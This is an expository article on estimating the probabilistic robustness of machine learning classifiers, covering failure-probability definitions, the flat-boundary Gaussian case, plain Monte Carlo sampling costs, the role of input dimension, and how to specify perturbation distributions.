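# Estimating the robustness of machine learning models in high-dimensional input spaces

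## What is being estimated

The robustness of a machine learning model is the degree to which its output stays the same when its input is disturbed. In ordinary use, disturbances come from sensor noise, measurement error, bad weather or data processing mistakes. An engineer about to deploy a model usually knows how often it is right on a clean test set, but not how often everyday disturbances will change its predictions. To find out, the engineer chooses a probability distribution that describes the disturbances and estimates the probability that a random draw from it will make the model fail. If failures are common, the engineer can estimate this probability by trying a few thousand random disturbances and counting the failures. But if failures happen once in ten million draws, and each draw requires running a large network, counting takes too much computation and other methods are needed.

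### A camera in poor light

An image classifier might receive small colour photographs from a camera in poor light and assign each to one of ten classes. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for testing such classifiers, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. The *input space* is the set of all possible lists of 3,072 numbers. Its *dimension* is 3,072, and each photograph is one point in it. The classifier divides the space into regions, each belonging to a class, and the *decision boundary* is the surface where regions of different classes meet.

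Noise moves the photograph to another point in the input space, and the prediction changes if that point lies across the decision boundary. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) include Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light, and shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light.

The *perturbation distribution* is the probability distribution that the assessor assumes for disturbances to an input in use. The simplest choice for the camera adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 values. The distribution may also depend on the photograph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, give the example of noise that is stronger in the darker parts of an image, and contrast it with temperature drift, which affects every image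 from the camera equally.

It also helps to know how close the model came to failing. A classifier computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Write z_i(x) for the score of class i on input x, and c for the class the model predicts on the undisturbed photograph. The *margin function* is then

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [ z_i(x) − z_c(x) ].

If "horse" scores 5.0 and the runner-up "deer" scores 3.5, s is −1.5. It rises to zero at the boundary, and the model has failed wherever s ≥ 0. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses this form, including for failures that don't involve class labels. In one example, a network gives an unmanned aircraft steering advice for avoiding a second aircraft, and s ≥ 0 means that the advice violates a safety property. For a model that outputs a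 number, failure can mean that the output changes by more than some tolerance.

### The failure probability

In *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, Scher and Trügler (2022) estimate the probability P that a trained model's prediction for a given input changes under disturbances that arise by chance or accident. They call P the *failure probability* and 1 − P the *real-world robustness*.

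The formula takes two steps. Let ε be the disturbance and p(ε | x) its probability density around the input x. Define an indicator L(x, ε) that equals 1 if f(x + ε) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise, where f is the model's prediction. L takes the value 1 with probability P and the value 0 with probability 1 − P, so its expected value is 1·P + 0·(1 − P) = P. And the expected value of any function of ε is the integral of that function weighted by the density of ε. Hence

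P(x) = E[L(x, ε)] = ∫ L(x, ε) p(ε | x) dε.

Both versions of the original paper misprint this integral. The first leaves out the density, so it gives the volume of the failure region. The 2023 revision restores the density but divides by that volume, which gives the average density over the region. No division is needed because the density already integrates to one. The worked cases in the appendix integrate the density over the correct region, so the error seems confined to the general formula.

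The same value of P can come from a small region of failures where perturbations often land or from a vast region where each point is unlikely, because the integral adds up the probability of all failures. P depends on both the model and the perturbation distribution, so it is undefined until that distribution is specified.

### The flat-boundary case

For most networks, nobody can solve the integral analytically. The one important exception is the case of Gaussian noise and a flat decision boundary, which also serves as a check on every estimator.

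Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at distance δ from the input, and each coordinate of ε is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let w be the direction of length 1 that points from the input straight at the boundary. The disturbed input crosses if and only if the disturbance reaches at least δ along w, that is, if w·ε ≥ δ. Now w·ε is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian. Its mean is 0 and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared components of w, which is 1. Dividing by σ gives a standard normal variable Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so

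P = Pr(Z ≥ δ/σ) = Φ(−δ/σ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Φ(0) is one half, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, and the function drops very fast as t decreases further. With σ = 0.1 and a boundary at δ = 0.23, the failure probability is Φ(−2.3), about 1%. Doubling the distance to 0.46 reduces it to Φ(−4.6), about two in a million, which makes failures some five thousand times rarer.

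The formula does not include the number of dimensions, even though the typical length of the noise grows with it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example for CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of σ√3072, or about 5.54, while a failure rate of 1% puts the boundary 0.23 away. The noise rarely crosses the boundary because its length is spread over 3,072 directions, and only the component along w matters.

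For two input features, Scher and Trügler reach the same result and write the robustness as ½ + ½ erf(δ/(σ√2)), which equals Φ(δ/σ). *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the robustness of a two-class linear model as Φ(c/(σ‖u‖)). Here c is the predicted class's lead in score and ‖u‖ is the rate at which that lead shrinks along the shortest path to the boundary, so c/‖u‖ is the distance δ. Real networks have curved boundaries, so for them the formula is at best an approximation. But an estimator that cannot reproduce Φ(−δ/σ) on a linear model should not be trusted on a network.

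### Attackers and chance

Most research on robustness has studied a different quantity, *adversarial robustness*, which concerns whether any perturbation within a set size makes the model fail, or the size of the smallest perturbation that does. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) adds a variant that looks for the most damaging perturbation within the limit. None of these questions involves a probability distribution over perturbations, which is appropriate for security because an attacker does not choose perturbations at random.

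Adversarial robustness depends only on whether any failure exists near an input, so it discards most of the information about accidental failures. Han and colleagues compare an input whose surroundings the model classifies correctly 99% of the time with one whose surroundings it classifies correctly only 1% of the time. Both have a failure nearby, so both count as equally non-robust in the adversarial sense, although ordinary noise would seldom cause an error on the first and almost always would on the second.

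The gap is just as wide on a real network. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.85% of clean photographs correctly, but none under the strongest attacks. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, the photographs it had classified correctly kept their label 97.64% of the time on average. This figure depends heavily on the noise. It fell to 47.07% at radius 0.12, and to 30.6% when the noise at that setting was Gaussian instead of uniform.

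Adversarial robustness can never exceed probabilistic robustness, as Wang and colleagues prove, because if no disturbance within the size limit causes a failure, no random draw from within the limit can cause one either. The proof requires a perturbation distribution that stays inside the limit, which excludes Gaussian noise, since a small share of its draws falls outside any radius. Training against attacks also improves robustness to random perturbations. In the PRBench tests, it raised the 47.07% to 94.85% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.83%.

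Webb and colleagues argue that a probability is more useful in practice than a yes-or-no answer. A network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly have some failures, so knowing that it is not perfectly robust doesn't help a manufacturer decide whether to deploy it. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, and the manufacturer can compare a probability with the acceptable level.

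### A changed data distribution

A model may also receive kinds of inputs that its training data did not represent, such as scans from another hospital. Researchers measure the effect on accuracy by collecting labelled inputs from the new setting and counting errors. This measures accuracy over a new population, not whether a little noise would change a particular prediction. The failure probability is defined for one input and its disturbed versions. It requires no true label or knowledge of the training data, and Scher and Trügler point out that the classifier could even be hand-coded. They also warn that a model that generalises well may not be robust in their sense.

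Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark for each side of this distinction. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity and measures accuracy. ImageNet-P uses sequences of slightly altered images and measures whether the prediction stays the same.

An estimate of P can be accurate for the disturbances the assessor modelled but still be wrong in use, because distribution shift may make the actual disturbances different.

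### One prediction or the average over many

*Local* robustness is a model's robustness at a single input. *Global* robustness, as used here, is the average of local robustness over the distribution of inputs the model will see. Which one to estimate depends on who needs the estimate. Scher and Trügler mention insurance, where someone may challenge an individual prediction. The insurer then has to defend that one decision, and good average robustness would not justify it.

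Scher and Trügler's most detailed example is a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport will be below 10 km. The weather data include ten alternative reconstructions for every time step, so they could estimate a separate perturbation distribution for each prediction. Robustness was nearly 1 for many test points and clearly lower for others, though never below 0.5. A forecaster can use these estimates to decide which predictions to check more closely.

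A developer comparing two models wants to know their average robustness. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical images taken on imperfect equipment. One version withstands every attack on 80% of images but often misclassifies the rest when random noise is added. A second version withstands far fewer attacks, but it is better for patients because it withstands 95% of random disturbances overall.

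A few fragile inputs can dominate the average failure probability. If 990 inputs out of 1,000 each fail once in a million draws and the other ten fail half the time, the average is 0.5%, which is far from the failure probability of any individual input. The PRBench results show a similar pattern. The ResNet-18 with average robustness of 97.64% had a failure probability above 1% on about a tenth of the photographs it classified correctly.

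In work on formal verification, such as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), "global robustness" means a condition that must hold across an entire region of input space, not just on average.

### A changed prediction or a wrong one

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three meanings of failure that other papers often leave implicit:

- prediction change: the model's output on the disturbed input differs from its output on the original
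- corrupted instance: the output on the disturbed input differs from the true label of the original
- error region: the output on the disturbed input differs from the true label of the disturbed input itself

The error-region definition usually can't be applied, because nobody has labels for the disturbed inputs. The other two definitions agree when the model classifies the original input correctly, but they can differ when it doesn't. If a network classifies a horse as a deer and keeps doing so under any amount of noise, its failure probability is 0 under the prediction-change definition and 1 under the corrupted-instance definition.

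Scher and Trügler define robustness by whether the prediction changes, which suits the insurer's question of whether an ordinary measurement error could have changed the decision. A real-world robustness near 1 is not evidence that the decision was correct. This definition is harder to defend for an average over a data set, because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would get a perfect score. For this reason, Wang, Webb and Rainforth compare the prediction with the true label instead. Zhang and colleagues exclude photographs that the model misclassifies to begin with, because they don't consider being "robustly wrong" worth measuring.

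### Names for the same quantity

The idea reached machine learning under several names at about the same time. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a "flip probability", the share of altered images for which the model's prediction differs from its prediction on the clean image or, for gradual changes such as rotation, on the previous frame. Webb and colleagues defined the integral in general form as the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution violates a property, and adapted multilevel splitting, a technique for estimating very small probabilities, to compute it. Wang and Zhang (2026) credit Webb and colleagues with the first formal definition.

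The usual term is now *probabilistic robustness*, both in applied work such as *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) and in work on training such as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026). *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* defines it as one minus the probability that the margin function reaches zero. Definitions under this name commonly limit disturbances to a ball of fixed radius around the input, but Scher and Trügler do not.

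| Term | Source | What counts as failure | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip probability | Hendrycks and Dietterich | changed prediction | average over images |
| Violation probability | Webb and colleagues | margin function at or above zero | one stated input distribution |
| Total statistical robustness | Wang and colleagues, 2019 | wrong label | average over the data |
| Average-case robustness | Han and colleagues | changed prediction | one input |
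| Real-world robustness | Scher and Trügler | changed prediction | one input |
| Probabilistic robustness | Zhao | changed prediction | one input, with an averaged version |
| Probabilistic robustness | Zhang and colleagues | wrong label | one input, then averaged over correctly classified ones |

The last two rows differ even though Zhao co-wrote both works. Such differences can affect published scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the code for an earlier training method seemed to include misclassified photographs in the robustness score, so they recomputed the score without them.

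## When plain sampling is enough and when it fails

*Plain sampling* means drawing independent disturbances from the perturbation distribution and measuring the share that make the model fail. It works on any model an assessor can run, and it is enough for moderate failure probabilities. It requires too many samples when failures are rare. The number of input dimensions, which several authors blame for this, is a separate problem with different remedies.

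### The procedure and its error

In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, the revised version of their 2022 paper, Scher and Trügler give the procedure in three steps:

1. Write a function that returns random disturbances from the perturbation distribution.
2. Draw n disturbances and add each one to the input.
3. Run the model on the n disturbed inputs and count the number k whose prediction differs from the original. The estimate of P is k/n.

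Each draw gives a result L of 1 (failure) or 0 (no failure). Since L² = L, its variance is E[L²] − E[L]² = P − P² = P(1 − P). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the estimate is

√(P(1 − P)/n).

Dividing by P gives the relative error, √((1 − P)/(nP)), which for small P is close to 1/√(nP). The product nP is the expected number of failures, so the accuracy depends on how many failures the assessor sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/P draws. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give engineers the same rule, that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. That 10% is one standard error, so roughly one estimate in three will be off by more than that. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

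How long this takes depends on the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, ran ResNet-50, a common image network, on 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph in 110 seconds on one graphics card. The table below shows how long plain sampling takes at that speed. Its last column applies when no draw fails.

| Failure probability P | Draws for 10% relative error | Time with ResNet-50 | Failure-free draws that put P below this value (95% confidence) |
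| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 900 | 1 second | 29 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 11 seconds | 299 |
| 0.001 | 10⁵ | 2 minutes | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 3 hours | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 31 hours | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁹ | 13 days | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 4 months | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3.5 years | 3 × 10⁹ |

### When no draw fails

When sampling finds no failures, the estimate of P is 0. The standard error formula then also gives 0, even though the estimate is still uncertain. A more useful measure is the largest P for which zero failures would not be surprising.

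The probability that n draws all succeed is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for P gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So if 10,000 draws produce no failures, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that P is below 0.0003, since a larger P would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. For 99.9% confidence, the level Cohen and colleagues use, the bound rises to 6.9/n.

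Sampling without finding a failure never shows that P is zero, even when the input space is small. Webb and colleagues drew 10¹⁰ samples for a network with six inputs and still missed failures that formal verification had proved to exist.

Showing that P lies below a limit takes only 3% as many draws as measuring a P equal to that limit. But to pass reliably, the model needs a P well below the limit. Even if the true P is a third of the limit, a run of that length contains one failure on average and has none only 37% of the time. With one failure in n draws, the 95% upper bound on P is about 4.7/n, so the assessor needs more draws to bring the bound below the limit. These bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact binomial calculation that is safer than the standard error when there are few failures.

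### The claim about dimension

The "curse of dimensionality" means that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Scher and Trügler write that this makes plain sampling "bound to fail" in high-dimensional spaces, because exploring the whole area around an input would take a huge number of draws. In their own tests, they used at most 32 input features.

The standard error depends only on P and n, so two problems with the same failure probability need the same number of draws to reach the same standard error, whether the input has four dimensions or a hundred thousand. Han and colleagues call plain sampling inefficient "especially for high-dimensional inputs", but later state that its error does not depend on dimension. They object to the roughly 10,000 draws per image that their estimates took to settle. They report that figure for both MNIST, a set of handwritten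 digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. The formula explains the figure without reference to dimension, because at 10,000 draws the standard error is at most 0.005 for any P.

Scher and Trügler also used 10,000 draws per input. To check that this was enough, they repeated the calculation 20 times and found correlations above 0.999 between the runs. This check is weak for rare failures. An input with P = 10⁻⁴ fails once per run on average, so its estimate has a relative error of 100%. But the resulting changes in robustness are so small that they hardly affect a correlation across all the test points. The problem would arise even on their smallest dataset, which has four measurements per iris flower.

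Sampling in very high dimensions is routine. *Randomized smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks commonly read at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. They used 100,000 samples per image for both, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. An ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds and a CIFAR-10 image took 15, because the networks were different and larger images take more computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 samples for each of 500 ImageNet photographs.

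Engineers who estimate failure probabilities for structures and machines tend to treat high dimension and small probability as separate problems. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) lists high dimension as an obstacle to deterministic search and small probability as the obstacle to plain sampling. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) gives a required sample size that grows as 1/P, where P is the failure probability.

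### The same noise in four dimensions and in 150,528

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 per value to an ImageNet photograph that lies at distance 0.5 from a flat decision boundary. In dimension d = 150,528, the squared length of the noise is a sum of d squared Gaussians, each with mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so it has mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d). The length is therefore close to σ√d = 38.8 and varies by only about σ/√2 = 0.07. Nearly every draw lands in a thin shell around the photograph, almost 80 times as far away as the boundary.

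With four input values and the same σ, the typical length is only 0.2, so most draws fall well short of the boundary. Yet the flat-boundary formula gives the same failure probability in both cases, Φ(−δ/σ) = Φ(−5), or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

Estimating this probability to within 10% takes about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws in either case. For the photograph, that takes more than four days on one GPU at the ResNet-50 speed. A small model with four inputs might finish in seconds, but only because each run takes less computation.

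Ford and colleagues checked how closely CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks follow the flat-boundary formula. For each test image they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. If the boundary were flat, that distance would be 2.33σ, and for most images it was close to that. This check provides little evidence about failures as rare as one in three million, which depend on the boundary much further out.

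### Noise of fixed total length

The result changes if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension grows. Suppose that the typical length is 1, so that σ = 1/√d, and that the boundary is at distance 0.1. Then P = Φ(−0.1√d):

| Dimension | σ per value | P | Draws for 10% relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 140 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 10⁻²³ | about 10²⁵ |

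Plain sampling fails at 10,000 dimensions, but only because P has dropped so low. That drop is real, so noise of this kind would almost never make the model fail in use either.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, which explains both examples. If v is a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, its squared components add up to 1, and each averages 1/d because no coordinate is special. The squared component of v along w, the direction that points straight at the boundary, also averages 1/d, so the component itself is typically about 1/√d in size. This component is the cosine of the angle between v and w, and a cosine of 1/√d corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees in 4 dimensions, 84 degrees in 100 and 89.4 degrees in 10,000.

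Noise of length 1 crosses a boundary at distance 0.1 only if the cosine of the angle between the noise and the perpendicular to the boundary is at least 0.1. That is a typical cosine in 100 dimensions but ten times the typical value in 10,000 dimensions, where the probability of crossing is therefore about Φ(−10). In the photograph example, the length of the noise grows in proportion to √d while the typical cosine shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so the two effects cancel.

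The right example depends on the source of the noise. Sensor noise has a strength per pixel that does not fall as pixels are added, so the photograph example fits it. A fixed total length is more common in research on attacks. The distance to the boundary can also change with resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel before their content becomes unrecognisable. For instance, shrinking a 224-pixel image to 56 pixels by averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of four. A network that learned a similar kind of averaging would have a lower failure probability on the larger image.

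### What does get harder with dimension

A grid with ten values per axis has 10,000 points in four dimensions and 10³⁰⁷² in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Better arrangements do not help much, because in d dimensions a ball of half the radius has only 2⁻ᵈ of the volume. Covering a ball with balls of half its radius therefore takes at least 2ᵈ of them, which is 16 in four dimensions and about 10⁹²⁵ for CIFAR-10. This is the problem Scher and Trügler have in mind when they write of exploring the whole area around an input, and it makes any method that has to check every region impractical in high dimensions.

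Plain sampling can estimate an average failure rate without covering the input space, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. It can miss a small region where the model fails. But if the perturbation distribution matches the random disturbances the model meets in use, a region that a million draws miss is very likely one that those disturbances seldom reach, though an attacker could still target it.

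Plain sampling is a poor way to find the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where 1% of draws cross a flat boundary, each failing draw is about 24 times as long as the smallest disturbance that would cause a failure. More draws barely help because they all have nearly the same length.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is not too curved, a disturbance in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the worst-case disturbance to change the prediction, where d is the input dimension. For ImageNet that factor is nearly 400. Within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions, the nearest failure should be √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest failure overall. They tested this on four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 samples for each. With m at one hundredth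 of d, the measured distances averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

*Specifying the perturbation distribution.* A general Gaussian distribution over d input values requires a variance for each value and a covariance for each pair, d(d + 1)/2 numbers in all. That is 55 numbers for the ten weather variables in the Graz airport example, 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image and 11 billion for an ImageNet photograph. Nobody can measure millions of numbers separately, so assessors simplify, usually by assuming that the errors are independent. This can change the robustness estimate substantially, and more draws cannot correct it. In the PRBench tests, the results for uniform and Gaussian noise differed by far more than the sampling error of a few thousand draws.

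Many alternatives to plain sampling for rare failures are themselves sensitive to dimension. According to *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026), training a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the model, takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. High dimension can also slow Markov chain samplers, which produce each new sample by modifying the previous one. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that fails more often and then corrects for it, because it scales poorly with dimension. An assessor who abandons plain sampling only because the input has many dimensions may therefore choose a method that high dimension affects more.

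### Deciding whether to stop at plain sampling

The decision depends on the tolerable failure rate and the cost of a model run. Reported running times give an idea of what one hour can achieve, although the hardware differs:

| Network | Source | Runs per second | Smallest P measurable to 10% in an hour | Bound on P after an hour with no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-input collision detector | Webb and colleagues | 56 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
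| Two hidden layers of 256 units, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Webb and colleagues | 4 million | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 110-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | 6,700 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Webb and colleagues | 1,400 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | 900 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Han and colleagues | 420 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

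Three of these networks take CIFAR-10 images as input, and their speeds differ by a factor of about 10,000. Network size explains much of this difference, but the code probably matters too, since ResNet-18 ran more slowly than a much larger network on ImageNet. Timing a batch of a few thousand runs is worthwhile before deciding that plain sampling is too slow.

The draws are independent, so they can run on many machines at once. A hundred cards would cut the four days of the photograph example to about an hour. Each machine needs its own random seed, or they will repeat the same draws and the true error will be larger than the formula gives.

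Estimating average robustness over a population of inputs takes far fewer runs than estimating the robustness of each input separately. The assessor can pick a new input at random for each draw, and the same formulas then apply to the average failure probability. Estimating an average P of 1% takes about 10,000 runs, while estimating P separately for 500 photographs, each with a P of 1%, would take five million. Separate bounds for many inputs also need a higher confidence level. If each of 500 bounds has 95% confidence, up to 25 could be wrong on average, compared with up to 0.5 at 99.9%.

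Let t be the tolerable failure rate and N the number of runs the assessor can afford, which is the available computing time divided by the time per run. Then:

- If N is below 3/t, even a run without failures cannot show that P is below t, and the assessor needs another method. Sampling might still reveal that the model is much worse than t.
- If N is between 3/t and 100/t, plain sampling can usually settle the matter when P is far from t on either side, but cannot measure a P close to t to within 10%. It makes sense to start with it and change methods only if the result is unclear.
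- If N is above 100/t, plain sampling is enough.

For ResNet-50 on a single photograph, the two thresholds are 33 seconds and 18 minutes at a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁴, so plain sampling is the obvious choice. At 10⁻⁶ they are 55 minutes and 31 hours. At 10⁻⁹ the lower threshold alone is 38 days.

The assessor should fix the number of draws in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good makes a favourable result by chance more likely, so the stated confidence no longer holds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) avoids this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remain valid however often the assessor checks them. Sampling can then stop early on inputs where the answer is clear, instead of using the customary 100,000 draws on each one.

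## Describing the perturbations and reducing their dimensions

The assessor has to specify the distribution of perturbations expected in the model's inputs before estimating how often those perturbations cause failures, because drawing more samples cannot correct a wrong distribution. Scher and Trügler describe specifying the distribution with either a formula for the probability density or a process that generates samples. The options in use range from a formula fitted to known sensor error to a generative model trained on examples, and they differ mainly in the data they require.

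### A formula from known sensor error

If an engineer can measure a sensor's error, the easiest way to describe it is with a multivariate Gaussian with mean zero. Its variances and covariances form the *covariance matrix*, which has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries for an input with d dimensions. Even for an MNIST digit of 784 pixels, that is 307,720 entries.

An engineer can estimate these numbers by photographing the same test card many times. With n photographs, the relative error of each standard deviation is about 1/√(2n), so an accuracy of 1% takes 5,000 photographs. If n is smaller than the number of pixels, the estimated noise has no variance in some directions, because n photographs vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions. For an MNIST-sized image, 100 photographs would give no variance in 685 of the 784 directions. The usual assumption of independent errors avoids this problem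 because it reduces the matrix to 784 variances, or to a single σ if all pixels have the same variance.

When failures are rare, a small error in σ causes a large relative error in the estimated failure probability. In the flat-boundary case with δ/σ = 3, understating σ by 10% makes the estimate too low by a factor of 3. With δ/σ = 5, the factor is 21.

The formula may also change from input to input. Scher and Trügler give the examples of a temperature sensor whose noise differs between high and low temperatures, and a percentage, which must stay between 0 and 100 even with errors.

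### Categorical features

A feature such as smoking status ("smoker" or "non-smoker") can't be wrong by a small amount, so a Gaussian does not suit it. Scher and Trügler suggest a *transition matrix* instead. For a feature with m possible values, this is an m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that value i changes to value j. Each row adds up to 1. To draw a disturbance, the assessor picks a new value using the probabilities in the row for the recorded value.

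If there are only a few such features, the assessor can skip sampling and calculate P exactly. For one feature, P is the sum of the row entries whose values change the prediction. Four features with five values each have 625 combinations, so the assessor can run the model on all of them and add up the probabilities of those that change the prediction.

Scher and Trügler describe the matrix as symmetric, so i is as likely to turn into j as j is to turn into i. This can give the wrong answer when some values are much more common than others. Suppose that 10% of an insurer's applicants smoke and that clerks enter the wrong value 5% of the time in both directions. Among 1,000 applicants, the clerks enter "smoker" for 95 smokers and 45 non-smokers, so 32% of the "smoker" entries are wrong. They enter "non-smoker" for 855 non-smokers and 5 smokers, so only 0.6% of those entries are wrong. If an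 applicant asks whether the decision could rest on a clerical error, the matrix should contain 32% and 0.6% instead of 5% for both. Scher and Trügler did not test a transition matrix in their experiments, and they removed the two categorical features from one of their datasets.

### Whether correlated errors change the estimate

To see how much the covariance matrix matters, Scher and Trügler estimated robustness under two matrices on each of two datasets. One matrix described independent errors with equal variance. They generated the other by filling a square matrix A with independent standard normal numbers, computing AᵀA and rescaling the result to match the first matrix's total variance.

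On the Iris data, with four measurements per flower, the choice of matrix changed the robustness estimates for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (here ten). On the Ionosphere data, with 32 continuous features from radar signals, a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units gave very similar results under both matrices. Scher and Trügler conclude that an accurate estimate requires knowledge of the actual disturbances, but they don't explain why the matrix mattered more for one dataset than the other.

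The number of features, d, probably accounts for much of the difference. Near a flat boundary, only the variance along w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, matters. For independent errors, this variance is 1/d of the total. For a random matrix of the kind they used, it is also 1/d on average, with a relative standard deviation of √((d − 1)/(d²/2 + 1)), which is 58% for four features and 25% for 32. Along any given direction, a random covariance matrix therefore resembles independent errors more closely as the number of features grows.

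The Ionosphere result is therefore weak evidence that correlations can be ignored in high dimensions, because real errors are not correlated at random. For instance, a drifting exposure setting brightens all pixels together, which puts most of the variance in one direction. Suppose all the variance of 32 features lies in a single direction at 60 degrees to w. The variance along w is then a quarter of the total, eight times the 1/32 expected with independent errors. If δ/σ was 3 for independent errors, P rises from 0.13% to 14%.

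### A simulator that generates samples

Some disturbances have no convenient formula, but a simulator can produce them, such as a weather model started from slightly different conditions or a graphics program that adds rain to a street scene. The assessor needs enough field records to set the simulator's inputs realistically. Methods that require a probability density can still work by treating the simulator's random numbers as the disturbance.

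Scher and Trügler took the ten alternative weather reconstructions for their Graz airport fog predictor from ERA5, a simulation of this kind that combines past observations with a forecasting model on a 25 km grid. Each reconstruction contains all ten variables, so comparing them also shows which errors occur together. Scher and Trügler trained the network on ERA5's best guess alone and used the ten reconstructions only to compute the covariance matrix for each test point.

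Ten versions are few for this purpose, because a standard deviation estimated from ten Gaussian values is typically off by about 23%. If the true δ/σ is 3, underestimating σ by that much gives an estimate of 0.005% for P, while overestimating it by that much gives 0.7%, about 150 times as high. Ten versions also vary around their own mean in at most nine directions, so a covariance matrix computed in the usual way has no noise in at least one direction of the ten-dimensional input space.

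The fog test also cannot show whether correlations between the weather variables matter, because Scher and Trügler compared the resulting robustness with the distance to the nearest failure an attack could find, not with the robustness under another covariance matrix. Repeating the calculation with the covariance matrix's off-diagonal entries set to zero would show whether the correlations matter.

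### Fixed suites of corruptions

When nobody has measured the disturbances, assessors often turn to a ready-made suite such as ImageNet-C. Running it requires only labelled test images. But its severity levels are not probabilities, and a failure probability also requires the share q_k of inputs in use that suffer each corruption k. If P_k is the failure probability under that corruption, then

P = Σ q_k P_k.

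Suppose a model fails on 30% of foggy images and 1% of clear ones. If 2% of the images in use are foggy, P is about 1.6%. A plain average of the two failure rates would give 15.5%.

Corruptions can also occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three corruptions with six severity levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) test the 91 combinations that involve at most two corruptions and train a random forest on the results to predict those for the other 125, which involve all three.

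They tested this on four image tasks and one language task. More than 90% of the 216 predicted accuracies were within 0.1 of the measured ones, although this count includes the combinations used for training. The forest had not seen any combinations with all three corruptions at level 3 or above, and its prediction of the average accuracy in that region was off by at most 0.109. The method needed roughly 60 to 80% fewer model runs. These errors are too large for measuring rare failures, but the predictions can help an assessor choose which combinations to sample more heavily.

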